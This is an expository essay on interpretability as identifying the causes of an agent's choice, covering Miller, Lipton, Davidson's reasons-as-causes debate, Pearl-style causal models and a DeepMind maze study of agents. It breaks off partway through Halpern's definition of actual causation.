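# Interpretability as Identifying What Caused an Agent's Action

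## What does it mean to call an agent's action interpretable?

Something is interpretable if it can be explained in terms that a person can understand. The term is used mostly in machine learning research, where programs learn rules from data and the people who built them often cannot tell why a program produced a given output. It applies just as well to people, animals and robots. Under the causal definition, an agent's action is interpretable when an observer can identify the factors that caused the agent to choose it.

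The law gives people one practical reason to want to know what caused an action, as Lipton (2018) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Causing a death on purpose is a different crime from causing one without intent, and whether an employer rejected an applicant because of race affects whether the decision was legal. Acts with different causes can look identical from the outside, so a court has to ask what caused them.

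### Agents, policies and factors

A hiker wants to reach a hut before dark. She comes to a fork and believes that both paths lead to the hut. A sign warns that the bridge on the right-hand path is down. She takes the left path, and someone watching from a ridge wonders why she chose it.

An agent is anything that selects actions in response to what it observes and to its internal state, such as the hiker, a dog or a delivery robot. An agent's policy is the rule by which it selects an action given its situation and internal state. A policy can be random, and an agent can follow one without being able to state it. A factor is any variable that might have influenced the choice, whether outside the agent (the sign) or inside it (the belief about the paths). The hiker's belief and goal are also latent variables, which the watcher cannot observe directly and has to infer.

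An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of just recording the value it takes. Taking the sign down before anyone arrives is an intervention. A counterfactual states what would have happened if some factor had been different, such as that the hiker would have gone right without the sign. The watcher can take the sign down for tomorrow's hikers and see what they do. But today's hiker can't repeat her first encounter with the fork, so the watcher has to infer the counterfactual about her from other evidence.

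With these terms the choice fits into one equation:

*a* = *f*(*o*, *m*, *u*)

Here *a* is the action, *f* is the policy, *o* is what the agent observes, *m* is its internal state, and *u* is chance. Identifying the factors behind *a* means finding which parts of *o*, *m* and *u* caused it, and how to do this differs for each.

- For *o*, the observer has to pick out the few observations that mattered. The hiker saw the sign, but also clouds, a stile and some sheep. The watcher has to get *o* itself right as well, since it contains what the agent took in and not everything that was there. If the hiker was looking at her phone as she passed the sign, the sign is not in *o* and does not explain the turn.
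- For *m*, the observer has to find which belief, goal or other inner state mattered, and what its value was. With a person this means inference. With a program, a researcher may be able to read all of *m* off the machine and still be stuck. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, make this point about deep neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple connected units: scientists can know the parameters of every unit and still struggle to map the activity of the units onto features they recognise.
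- For *u*, the observer has to find out whether the choice would have come out differently on another draw. If the hiker tossed a coin, the coin is the answer, and a watcher who credits her fondness for woodland has named a cause that played no part.

The three also interact. The sign made the hiker go left only because she wanted to reach the hut. Someone who had come to photograph the broken bridge would have read the same sign and gone right. Whether the sign, her goal, or both count as causes depends on a formal definition of causation, but an explanation that includes only *o* will usually be incomplete.

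The policy *f* has causes too, such as the hiker's upbringing or a program's training data. One could call these more distant causes of the action. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt uses "transparency" for questions about how people designed and tested a system, and "interpretability" for questions about how the system works and how it came to a specific output. The equation follows the same division by taking *f* as given.

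### One action or a whole policy

Explaining one action means explaining why *f* produced that *a* from the values *o*, *m* and *u* had at the time, while explaining a policy means describing *f* over their whole range of values. Machine-learning researchers call an explanation of a single output local and an explanation of a whole model global.

The local task of explaining a single output is much easier than understanding a whole model at once. According to Mittelstadt, a local explanation need not cover every step that led to the output, and one critically influential feature can be enough. Understanding a whole model requires following the logic that leads to all its possible outputs, which Mittelstadt considers practical only for relatively simple models with few features and few interactions. Researchers often take an intermediate approach and fit a simple model that imitates a complex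 one over a limited region of inputs. They must then trade off how much insight the simple model gives, how simple it is and how large a region it covers.

Knowing the policy is not enough to tell why the agent acted on a particular occasion. The watcher may know that this hiker nearly always obeys signs but wrongly conclude that she obeyed this one today, when she never saw it. Conversely, the watcher may be sure that the sign caused her to turn today but have no idea what she will do at the next fork, where there is no sign.

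The causal definition concerns single actions, which matches the scope of *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology. Miller focuses on what he calls everyday explanations, in which someone is told why a particular event or decision occurred, and says less about explanations of general relationships, such as those in science.

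### The four parts of the definition

The first part is an observer. Whether an action is interpretable depends on who is looking, what they already know and what evidence they can get. The hiker's turn may be interpretable to her walking companion but opaque to the watcher on the ridge. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) defines an interpretation as the understanding that someone gains of the cause of a system's decision when presented with an explanation. Observers also have different aims. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives the examples of a data scientist who looks for a model's shortcomings, a statistician who looks for patterns in the data and a doctor who hopes to see that the predictions are sane. Some writers fix the audience by convention. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reserves "explainability"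 for explanation aimed at ordinary people and "interpretability", in its narrower sense, for explanation aimed at theorists. The causal definition doesn't seem to require choosing one audience, as long as anyone who calls an action interpretable can say to whom.

An observer must also be able to identify these factors, though an action that nobody has looked into may still be interpretable. More importantly, identifying the factors means getting them right, so an observer who is satisfied with a false story about the hiker has not interpreted her action, however good the story.

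Having a full record of the causes of an agent's action should not count as identifying them. If it did, every program would be interpretable to anyone who had a copy. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, gives as its example of a complete explanation one that would reveal all of a neural network's internal parameters and the mathematics behind it. Erasmus and colleagues, whose argument Beisbart and Räz discuss, go further and hold that such networks are already explainable, since one can regard a network as a causal network and explain its behaviour causally. In their view, the only problem is that the explanation is too complex to understand. Beisbart and Räz find the resulting distinction between "explainable" and "interpretable" rather stipulative, and reply that computer scientists would hardly strive for explainability if it were so easy to achieve.

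The factors that caused a choice differ from factors that merely accompany it, and from the causes of the outcome the agent cares about. Lipton illustrates the second difference with a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that was trained to predict the probability that a patient would die of pneumonia. The model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because doctors had treated such patients more aggressively and they had done better as a result. An explanation that the model gave a low score because the patient had asthma correctly identifies a cause of the score. Asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia, but that is a fault in the model rather than in the explanation.

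By Mittelstadt's very high standard, a model is fully interpretable only if a human can understand "the full set of causes of a given output". Taken literally, the full set for the hiker would include the people who cut the path and the storm that took out the bridge. Miller reports that people rarely expect a complete cause and settle for one or two causes. A workable standard lies somewhere between these, and it is probably better to treat interpretability as a matter of degree than to look for an exact number of causes that the observer must find.

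Last, the agent must have chosen the action from alternatives. If the hiker had slipped and slid down the left-hand slope, there would be causes to find but no choice to interpret. The explanation depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Miller calls explanations contrastive because people ask why one thing happened instead of another, which he terms the foil. The sign explains why the hiker went left instead of right, but not why she went left instead of turning back. To explain that, the watcher has to mention the hut. An observer may therefore have identified the factors that explain an action relative to one alternative but not relative to another.

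### Where the wording comes from

The nearest published definition is "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". It appears in Miller's survey, which credits it to Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017), a workshop paper that surveys the field. Later works credit it differently. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* credits Miller together with Biran and Cotton for a version that replaces "cause of a decision" with "causes of a prediction". Molnar's *Interpretability*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, credits the definition to Miller alone.

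The definition that Beisbart and Räz quote from Biran and Cotton is different: a system is interpretable if its "operations can be understood by a human", either through introspection or through an explanation. It does not mention causes. *Explain To Decide* quotes the same words and adds that Miller adapted them. It seems that Biran and Cotton supplied the idea of human understanding and that the causal phrasing is known from Miller, who did not claim it as his own.

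In practice, an action can fit one wording but not the other. A mechanic may thoroughly understand a vending machine's operations and still not know why it just rejected a particular coin. A customer who sees that the coin is bent knows the cause without understanding the machine's operations.

Miller's phrase is about decisions, and much of the literature that uses it concerns programs that sort images or score loan applications. It also applies to agents, because Miller uses "decision" as a general term for the outputs of AI systems, including the selection of actions. The causal definition differs from Miller's phrase in requiring the observer to identify factors rather than understand a cause. This makes it easier to check, because one can compare a list of factors with the facts, whereas an observer can feel they understand a cause even when their account of it is false.

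### Predicting the output

Besides Miller's definition, Molnar gives one from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in which interpretability is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. Mittelstadt gives the same definition but adds that the person must be well informed. This definition is appealing because anyone can measure interpretability by asking people for predictions and counting how many are correct.

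An example from Lipton shows how an observer can pass this test but fail the causal one. Suppose that basketballs are the only orange objects in a collection of images. A program that learns from the collection may come to label every orange object a basketball, and it will do very well even on unseen images from the collection. An observer who believes that the program recognises basketballs by their shape and seams will predict its labels correctly every time, despite being wrong about what causes them. An intervention, such as painting a basketball blue or showing the program a pumpkin, would expose her error.

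A defender of the predictive definition can reply that the predictions should also cover the blue ball and the pumpkin. This is a good reply, but it changes the definition. Someone who can predict how changing each factor would change the output already knows a lot about which factors the output depends on, so the amended definition is close to the causal one.

In the opposite case, the hiker decides that heads means left, tosses a coin, gets heads, and goes left. A companion who sees all this knows exactly what caused the turn, but had no better than an even chance of predicting it before the toss.

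### Stepping through the computation

Lipton describes a stricter standard, simulatability, which he treats as one of several senses of transparency. To understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce the output. Lipton says this standard does not favour any one type of model. A large enough linear model or a deep enough decision tree can be less simulatable than a compact neural network, although people often assume that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not.

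Someone can meet the standard of simulatability without knowing what caused an agent's action. Suppose a clerk has the few dozen weights of a small network that steers a robot, and the robot's sensor readings as a column of unlabelled numbers. She can do the arithmetic and get "left", as the robot did, without knowing what about the corridor made it turn. Because she can simulate the network, she could find out by changing the numbers one at a time and repeating the calculation, provided someone told her what each number stood for.

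People's actions can be interpretable even though, as Lipton notes, humans have none of the forms of transparency he lists. Nobody can step through what happened in the hiker's brain, but her companion, who knows about the hut, the hour and the sign, may know why she went left. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* allows for this with a separate category, post hoc interpretation, which covers explanations given after the fact that do not describe the mechanism. Lipton cautions that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another.

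*One Way to Think About ML Transparency* raises a further objection. If a human must be able to carry out the whole procedure, then a simulatable model can perform at human level at best, so no model that outperforms people could be interpretable. The causal definition doesn't have this limit. An observer can learn that a chess program's move depended on an undefended rook by removing the rook and seeing that the program chooses a different move, even if she could never beat the program herself.

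### Behaviour that fits an observer's expectations

Researchers in robotics and automated planning use another family of definitions, which apply directly to actions. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) classifies them. In its scheme, the agent has a planning problem, made up of a model of how the world works, a current state and a goal. The observer has a version of the same problem in mind, which may differ from the agent's.

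A plan is explicable to the extent that it is close to what the observer expects, given a goal she takes as known. After the plan's first steps, the fewer continuations that would still reach that goal in the observer's version of the problem, the more predictable the plan is. Legibility applies when the observer is unsure which of several candidate goals the agent has. A plan is legible if it quickly leaves only a few that the agent could still be pursuing.

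Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that crosses a grid of cells and cannot go backwards. When there are three possible goals, a route is legible if it heads clearly towards one of them from the first step, rather than leaving all three possible. When there is one known goal, several routes may be equally short. All of them are explicable, but a route is predictable only if its first step leaves a single way to finish.

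All these measures compare the agent's behaviour with the observer's version of the problem, whether or not that version is true of the agent. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a plan can therefore be explicable and predictable even if the observer is wrong about the agent's goal, because the agent may reach the expected goal while doing something else. The watcher may be sure that the hiker wants shelter and correctly predict that she will walk straight to the hut, when she is going there only to return a borrowed stove to the warden. Legibility has the same gap, since the set of candidate goals need not contain the true one.

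The grid also shows that an action can be inexplicable even when the observer can identify its cause. The robot takes a detour where the observer expected it to go straight to the goal. Its arm sticks out and might hit the wall on the direct route, but the observer did not know about the arm. The detour is inexplicable to her in the technical sense because it is a worse plan than the one she had in mind. Once an engineer tells her about the arm, she can name the cause of the detour precisely. The detour is still not what she expected when she saw it, and it would count as explicable only if measured against her updated expectations.

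## Is an agent's reason for acting also the cause of the action?

If someone asks the hiker why she went left, she will probably give a reason, such as that the bridge on the other path was down. The causal definition requires an observer to identify the factors that caused her choice. If reasons are a kind of cause, her answer meets that requirement as long as it is true. Otherwise, an observer could know why she went left, in the everyday sense, and still not meet the definition.

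The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* defines a normative reason as one that favours or justifies an action in the judgement of a well-informed, impartial observer. A motivating reason is one that the agent takes to favour her action and that guides her in acting. If wardens have mended the bridge and forgotten to take down the sign, the hiker has no normative reason to avoid the right-hand path, but she may still have a motivating one. The dispute over whether reasons are causes concerns motivating reasons.

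### Davidson's primary reasons

In the early 1960s many philosophers believed that a reason could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, gives Donald Davidson most of the credit for overturning this consensus. He published his argument in 1963 in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", later the opening essay of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

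Davidson says that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls the attitude a pro attitude, and the attitude and belief together a primary reason. Pro attitudes include desires, moral views, social conventions, economic prejudices and passing fancies. An agent can have a pro attitude towards an action without thinking it worth doing, as when a man wants all his life to drink a can of paint but doesn't think it worthwhile even at the moment he gives in.

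People rarely state both parts of a primary reason. A sailor who says she is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing doesn't need to add that she wants to stop it.

A reason also explains an action only under some descriptions. Davidson flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler he knows nothing about. In his view he has done one thing, and these are four descriptions of it. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it was not his reason for alerting the prowler. He builds this into a condition, C1, which in outline runs:

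A primary reason for an action under a given description must consist of the agent's pro attitude towards actions with some property and the agent's belief that the action, under that description, has that property.

For the switch, *F* is the property of turning on the light. Davidson then adds condition C2, that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

### The missing "because"

Suppose a man wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will help, but he exercises only because a friend dared him to. His wish and his belief meet C1, but they are not why he exercised. Davidson argues that something has to turn "he exercised *and* he wanted to lose weight" into "he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight", and that only causation seems able to do this.

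The same can happen to the hiker at the fork. She wants to avoid the broken bridge, and she would also like to see a waterfall that she knows is on the left-hand path. Either desire would make turning left reasonable. But suppose the waterfall never crossed her mind at the fork, and she turned only because of the sign. A watcher who says she went left to see the waterfall is offering a rationalisation, an account that makes an action look reasonable without naming what produced it. (Davidson uses "rationalization" for any explanation by the agent's reasons, including the true ones.) The watcher is right about what she wants and believes, so checking whether his story is reasonable won't expose the mistake. Observers who follow a principle of charity, and assume that agents are mostly reasonable, can easily produce such stories.

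Agents can make this mistake about themselves. Davidson imagines someone who wants both to save Charles pain and to have him out of the way. This person poisons Charles, but may be wrong about which motive made him do it. He can be wrong only if the two motives played different roles, which Davidson can explain by saying that one caused the action and the other did not.

Some of Davidson's opponents thought that an action's setting, rather than a cause, could explain it. A. I. Melden's *Free Action* discusses a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn, knowing that he ought to signal and how to do it. Melden suggests that in these circumstances raising his arm is signalling, and that we explain the action by seeing it as signalling. Davidson replies that the circumstances give the driver a reason to raise his arm but don't show that he raised it for that reason, since he may have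 been waving to a friend.

Speaks's lecture notes, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (2004), describe the main argument for C2, the thesis that a primary reason for an action is its cause, as the claim that there is no real alternative. The strength of that argument depends on how thoroughly people have looked for alternatives. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004), a dissertation, finds that the argument is more complicated than people suppose and that it fails.

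One non-causal answer is that the agent's intention at the time determines her reason for acting. On this view, the man exercised to lose weight if, while exercising, he intended to lose weight by doing so. This rules out the watcher's story about the waterfall, since the hiker had no such intention. But the same problem seems to arise for intentions. A person can have an intention that plays no part in what she is doing, so we still need to know what makes this intention the one she is acting on.

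### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe was among the philosophers Davidson was answering. An action is intentional, according to Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, namely the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, sets out three circumstances in which it does not apply:

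- The agent did not know she was doing it. A man who is spraying grass killer on his lawn, thinking it is weed killer, has no answer to "Why are you spraying grass killer?" except surprise.
- The movement was involuntary, like the jerk the body sometimes gives as one falls asleep.
- The answer only gives evidence that the action will happen, or states a cause.

"For no particular reason" does not belong on the list because it answers the question, just as "none" answers "How much money do you have in your pocket?"

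Anscombe accepts that mental events can cause behaviour, as in "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled". A mental cause is whatever someone would report if asked what she saw, heard, felt or thought that led up to the action. But a motive, Anscombe says, is "not a cause at all". Someone who says that a man acted out of friendship is inviting the listener to see the action in a certain light. An avenger who says "he killed my brother" gives a reason because he thinks of the killing as bad and of his own act as doing harm. Anscombe admits that the line between reasons and causes is not always sharp, and gives "I put it down because he told me to" as a borderline case.

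Singh calls an explanation interpretive if it makes sense of an action from the agent's own perspective. On Anscombe's view, such an explanation does not reduce to a causal one.

Davidson can accept much of this. He agrees that a reason redescribes an action and places it in a familiar pattern, and C1 already requires that the agent saw something favorable in the action. But he denies that this keeps reasons from being causes. For example, calling an injury a burn redescribes it in terms of its cause.

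It is harder to see how Anscombe would decide whether the sign or the waterfall was the hiker's reason for turning, since each makes sense of the turn from the hiker's perspective. The hiker's own answer may not settle it, even if it is sincere, because Anscombe herself asks whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are. Her example is a man who pumps water into a house, knowing it will poison the people inside, and says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job.

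### The logical-connection argument

Melden and others also had a more general argument that reasons cannot be causes. Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, shows how little it needs:

1. There is a conceptual connection between a person's reasons for acting and her actions.
2. Between a cause and its effect there is only a contingent relation, never a logical one. (Sayre-McCord calls this Hume's Principle.)
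3. So reasons do not cause actions.

The first premise has some appeal. If a woman says she wants the light on, believes that the switch will turn it on, and has nothing against flipping it, but sits still, we start to doubt that she wants the light on. Leading to action seems to be part of what wanting is.

Davidson replies that logical relations hold between descriptions, while causal relations hold between events, and one event can have many descriptions. If *A* caused *B*, we can also describe *A* as "the cause of *B*". The sentence "the cause of *B* caused *B*" is true by logic, but *A* still caused *B*. This example shows the mistake in an inference that Cam (1978), in *The Logical Connection Argument*, attributes to Melden and others, that because cause and effect must be distinct things, their descriptions must be independent too.

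He also doubts that the connection in the first premise is as close as the argument requires. Suppose wanting to turn on the light meant only being ready to do whatever one believed would turn it on. The want would then explain the flip of the switch in the way that solubility explains why a sugar lump dissolved in water. That explains little, but it is still informative, because things can dissolve in water for other reasons. Actual wants involve more than this readiness, since people also express them in feelings and other actions.

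H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré raise a related objection in *Causation in the Law*, where they hold that ordinary causal statements imply generalisations, while explanations by reasons do not. If a man hands over his wallet because someone threatened him, it does not follow that he would do so again in the same circumstances. Davidson replies that anyone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, although hardly anyone knows a law that predicts which blows will break which windows.

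Davidson thinks that some law must cover each pair of cause and effect, but the law may use quite different concepts from the ones we use to describe them. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* caused a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody would look for a law relating events reported on those pages. The laws that cover actions may be neurological, chemical or physical. Davidson's view still requires beliefs and desires to be real causes, whereas Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" lets an observer attribute them to predict behaviour without assuming that they are.

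### The climber who lets go

The hardest problem for the causal view comes from Davidson's own later essay "Freedom to Act" (1973). In it, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

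The climber's want and belief are the right kind of pair for a primary reason, and they caused him to loosen his hold. But he did not let go for that reason, or for any other. Philosophers call this kind of route from an attitude to a movement a deviant causal chain. As Brewer puts the problem, an action can depend causally on a desire that also gives the agent a reason for it, but we need something more to say that she acted for that reason.

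The causal chain can also depart from the agent's plan after the agent has acted. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man fired intentionally and caused the death he wanted, but it is doubtful that he killed his victim intentionally.

Speaks stresses that the 1963 essay gives only necessary conditions for acting intentionally. To make them sufficient, Davidson would have to add that the attitudes caused the action "in the right way", and then say what the right way is.

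### Attempts to say what the right way is

David Armstrong proposed that the chain of events must roughly match the agent's practical reasoning. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, the bullet would enter the victim's body, and the victim would die. His reasoning didn't include the pigs, so the proposal handles that case. Davidson was not sure whether it solved every case of that kind, but he thought the climber presented an insurmountable problem. We could require that the climber also formed a want to loosen his hold. But we would then have to say how the original want and belief caused this new want, and how the new want caused his hands to open, since nerves could intervene at either point.

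*What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* (Keil 2007) considers, among other strategies, one based on causal immediacy: an attitude must produce the movement directly, with no attack of nerves in between. But many events in the brain and muscles always come between the attitude and the movement, so a defender has to say which intermediate steps are acceptable. That is hard to do without already knowing what separates a normal chain from a deviant one.

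A more promising repair treats the climber and the gunman differently. As Speaks reports it, the repair distinguishes basic actions, which an agent does without doing anything else first, such as opening a hand, from non-basic ones, such as killing someone by firing a gun. A basic action is intentional if the agent guides it throughout. A non-basic action is intentional only if it comes about according to the agent's plan. This gives the right answer in both cases. The gunman's plan did not include the pigs, and the climber was not guiding his hands, because he could not have kept them closed in response if his companion had suddenly found a foothold. But guidance seems to be a causal notion too. If it means that the agent's attitudes keep adjusting the movement "in the right way", the account relies on the phrase it was meant to explain.

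Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, proposes keeping Harry Frankfurt's idea of guidance and giving up the attempt to rescue the causal theory. In his view, an agent's control over what she does is what makes it an action. Singh reports a more basic objection from Anscombe's side, that causal theorists start with a bare event and then add a mental cause to make it intentional. On this view, once they have separated the reason from the action, no causal link can properly rejoin them.

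Another option is to let science discover the right way for a reason to cause an action. Speaks compares this with causal theories of perception, and asks whether it leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents' is. To some extent it does, though a causal theorist can at least say where to look for the explanation.

Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a reason to cause an action. Keil defends this "defeatism", as he calls it, and thinks it contains a valuable insight. The repairs handle some of the familiar examples, but none defines the right way without raising the same question again. Still, in the climber's case there is a cause but no reason for which he acted. To show that reasons need not be causes, an opponent would need the reverse, an action that a reason explains without having caused it.

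### Facts, beliefs and mistakes

Davidson says reasons are pairs of mental states. Jonathan Dancy rejects this in *Practical Reality* (2000). When the hiker decides which way to go, she thinks about the bridge, not her own mind. On Dancy's view, her reason is that the bridge is down, which is a fact about the world as she sees it. Singh considers the book's position close to Anscombe's.

Sometimes a belief is itself a person's reason for acting. A man who notices that he believes his colleagues are poisoning his tea may see a doctor because he believes it. If he stops drinking the tea, his reason is what he believes, that the tea is poisoned. Davidson's account describes both reasons as mental states and can blur this difference. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, likewise holds that Davidson's answer has made it hard to see where the agent's own reasons belong in the explanation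 of an action.

False beliefs are the main difficulty for Dancy. Davidson describes a man who boards a plane marked "London" because he wants to go to London, England. The plane is going to London, Ontario. This is no problem for Davidson, because false beliefs can cause actions just as true ones can. But if the man's reason was the fact that the plane was going to England, there was no such fact. Dancy accepts that an explanation of this kind can cite something false, so we can say that the man boarded because, as he supposed, the plane was going to England. People do talk like this, and an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly explains the action of a character called Galahad by "the reasons he took himself to have", even though they rest on false beliefs. However, this does not work as an account of causes, because a flight to England that was never going to happen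 did not cause the man to board.

One can accept Dancy's point about what the agent is thinking about and still look for the cause in her belief. Intervening on the bridge has a different effect from intervening on her belief. If wardens mend the bridge but leave the sign, the hiker will still go left, but she will go right if someone convinces her that the bridge is sound, whatever its actual condition. The bridge's condition affects her choice only through what she believes about it. To interpret her action, an observer should say both what she believed and that believing it caused her to go left.

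### How people explain behaviour

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people ordinarily mean by "Why did she do that?" The psychologist Bertram Malle has studied how people answer the question. In *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (1997), he describes ordinary explanation as resting on its own conceptual framework.

Psychologists traditionally classified explanations as citing either the person or the situation, and had participants rate them on scales. *Conceptual Structure and Social Functions of Behavior Explanations* instead analyses explanations people give in their own words, and finds that people make finer distinctions.

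One of these distinctions, between an agent's reason and the causal history of that reason, bears directly on the causal definition. Knobe and Malle illustrate it with Jessie, who has punished her son. We might explain this by saying that he broke the window or by saying that she is a tyrant. Jessie might well have thought that she should punish her son because he broke the window, but she would not have thought that she should punish him because she was a tyrant. Her character may have led her to punish him, but she was probably not aware of it when she decided. Knobe and Malle therefore call it a factor in the causal history of her reason, along with other traits, emotions and bodily states. The older classification groups "she wanted to teach him a lesson" with "she is a tyrant" because both cite the person, though only the first gives a reason of Jessie's.

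The findings concern the distinctions people make when they explain actions. They do not show whether Davidson or Anscombe is right, because people could distinguish reasons from background causes even if both caused the action. They also do not show that the explanations people give are true. Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, propose a rival classification of everyday explanations. It has seven categories, including goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions, and they hold that different types of behaviour lead people to look for different types of causes. Their scheme would also separate what Jessie was trying to achieve from what she is like.

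### What the observer has to name

On Davidson's view, an observer who explains an action by the agent's reasons must name a belief and a pro attitude, such as a desire, that show what the agent saw in the action and that caused it in the right way. Naming causes alone is not enough, since a list of events in the brain would not show what the agent saw in the action.

For Anscombe, naming an action's causes is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the agent's reasons. Someone can see that an action was revenge without tracing its causes, and tracing them may reveal only what led up to it. Dancy's position has a similar consequence, because the consideration that an agent acts on need not be a cause or even be true. If either is right, the causal definition can still be a good account of what it takes to know how a choice came about, but not of what it takes to understand the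 agent's reasons.

The waterfall case favours Davidson's view that explaining an action by the agent's reason requires identifying a cause. The watcher was right about everything the hiker wanted and believed, so without causes it is hard to say what he got wrong. Malle's distinction gives a reason to doubt that identifying a cause is enough. An observer who says that the hiker went left because she once fell through a rotten bridge may have named a real cause without knowing that she read the sign.

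The causal definition excludes some deviant chains because it concerns only the causes of an agent's choice. The climber made no choice, so there is none to interpret. But a deviant chain can also lead to a choice. Suppose the climber's wish to be rid of his companion makes him so ashamed that he chooses to let go of the rope to cover his face. The wish is then a cause of his choice, and it would also make letting go reasonable. An observer who concludes that he let go to be rid of his companion has found a real cause but misunderstood what he did. She would also have to know how the wish led to the choice.

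## What makes a factor the cause of a choice?

To show how a wish or a sign led to a choice, an observer must specify which variables depend on which. A structural causal model does this with an equation for each variable, showing how other variables determine its value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the now-standard form of these models.

A simple model of the hiker has four variables, each equal to 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false: *Sign* (the warning sign is up), *Belief* (she believes the bridge is down), *Goal* (she wants to reach the hut) and *Left* (she takes the left path). Two equations connect them:

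*Belief* = *Sign*

*Left* = min(*Belief*, *Goal*)

By the second equation, she goes left if she believes the bridge is down and wants to reach the hut, and otherwise she goes right. Conditions outside the model, such as the wardens' rounds and her plans for the day, determine *Sign* and *Goal*. A full set of values for these conditions is called a context.

The right side of each equation determines the left side, but not the reverse. An intervention, which Pearl writes with the do-operator, replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. If a friend phones the hiker and convinces her that the bridge is sound, do(*Belief* = 0) replaces the equation *Belief* = *Sign* with *Belief* = 0. *Left* becomes 0, but the sign is still up. By contrast, an observer who merely learns that she thinks the bridge is sound, and knows of no phone call, can conclude that there is no sign.

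### An agent that followed the floor

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) used the difference between observing and intervening to find out what guided two artificial agents through a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lay at the end of one arm, and the floor was either grass or sand. The researchers trained agent A only in mazes where the pill was always on the left with one floor and always on the right with the other. They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and side.

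As long as floor and pill went together, both agents nearly always found the pill, and nobody watching could have told which of the two they were following. The researchers then switched the pill's side at random, whatever the floor, and separately changed the floor at random. They estimated these probabilities from 1,000 simulated runs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is seen on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
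| Goes right when the pill is seen on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when researchers put the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when researchers put the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when researchers lay grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Goes right when researchers lay sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Agent B went to the pill wherever the researchers put it. Agent A relied on the floor, so it found the pill only about half the time once the floor was no longer correlated with the pill's location.

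Agent A was following the floor, although the paper is inconsistent about which floor went with which side. Its description of agent A's training pairs sand with left and grass with right, but in its results agent A goes left on grass and right on sand. The results are probably correct, since a second experiment in the paper also pairs grass with left.

To work out the effect of placing the pill, the researchers used Pearl's adjustment formula:

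P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor)

The sum averages the probability that the agent goes left when the pill is on the left over the two floors, weighting each floor by how common it is overall. Agent A nearly always goes left on one floor and rarely on the other, so the average is close to a half. The observed probability is 0.996 because, without an intervention, a pill on the left always comes with the floor that makes agent A go left.

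Interventions can also show whether a factor inside the agent mattered. In the second experiment, the floor at the entrance indicated which way to turn at the far end of a wide corridor, where the agents could no longer see it. One agent had an internal memory and the other did not, yet both turned the correct way at least 97% of the time. Déletang and colleagues then pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor. The agent with a memory still reached the correct arm with probability 0.996. For the agent without one, the probability fell to 0.107 in one direction and 0.004 in the other, because it had been keeping to one side of the corridor and using its position to determine which way to turn.

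### The cause of one action

These results show what an agent tends to respond to. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes general causal statements, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from statements of actual causation, which concern particular events. Under the causal definition, interpretability means identifying the actual causes of an agent's action.

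Under the but-for test, which lawyers use, a factor caused an event if the event would not have happened without it. The test works for the hiker. Setting *Sign* to 0 makes *Left* 0, and so does setting *Goal* to 0. So the sign and her goal both caused her to go left, as did her belief.

The test breaks down when either of two factors would have been enough. Suppose a night porter leaves the building whenever he hears the fire alarm or sees smoke:

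*Leave* = max(*Alarm*, *Smoke*)

One night an engineer tests the alarm just as a pan burns in the kitchen. The porter hears the alarm and sees the smoke at the same moment, and leaves. Either one alone would have made him leave, so by the but-for test neither caused him to leave, although he obviously left because of what he heard and saw.

### Halpern's three conditions

Halpern repairs the test by letting the observer hold some facts fixed. In his modified definition, the candidate cause *X* = *x* can involve one variable or several together. In a given model and context, it is an actual cause of an action if it meets three conditions:

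- AC1: *X* = *x* and the action both occurred.
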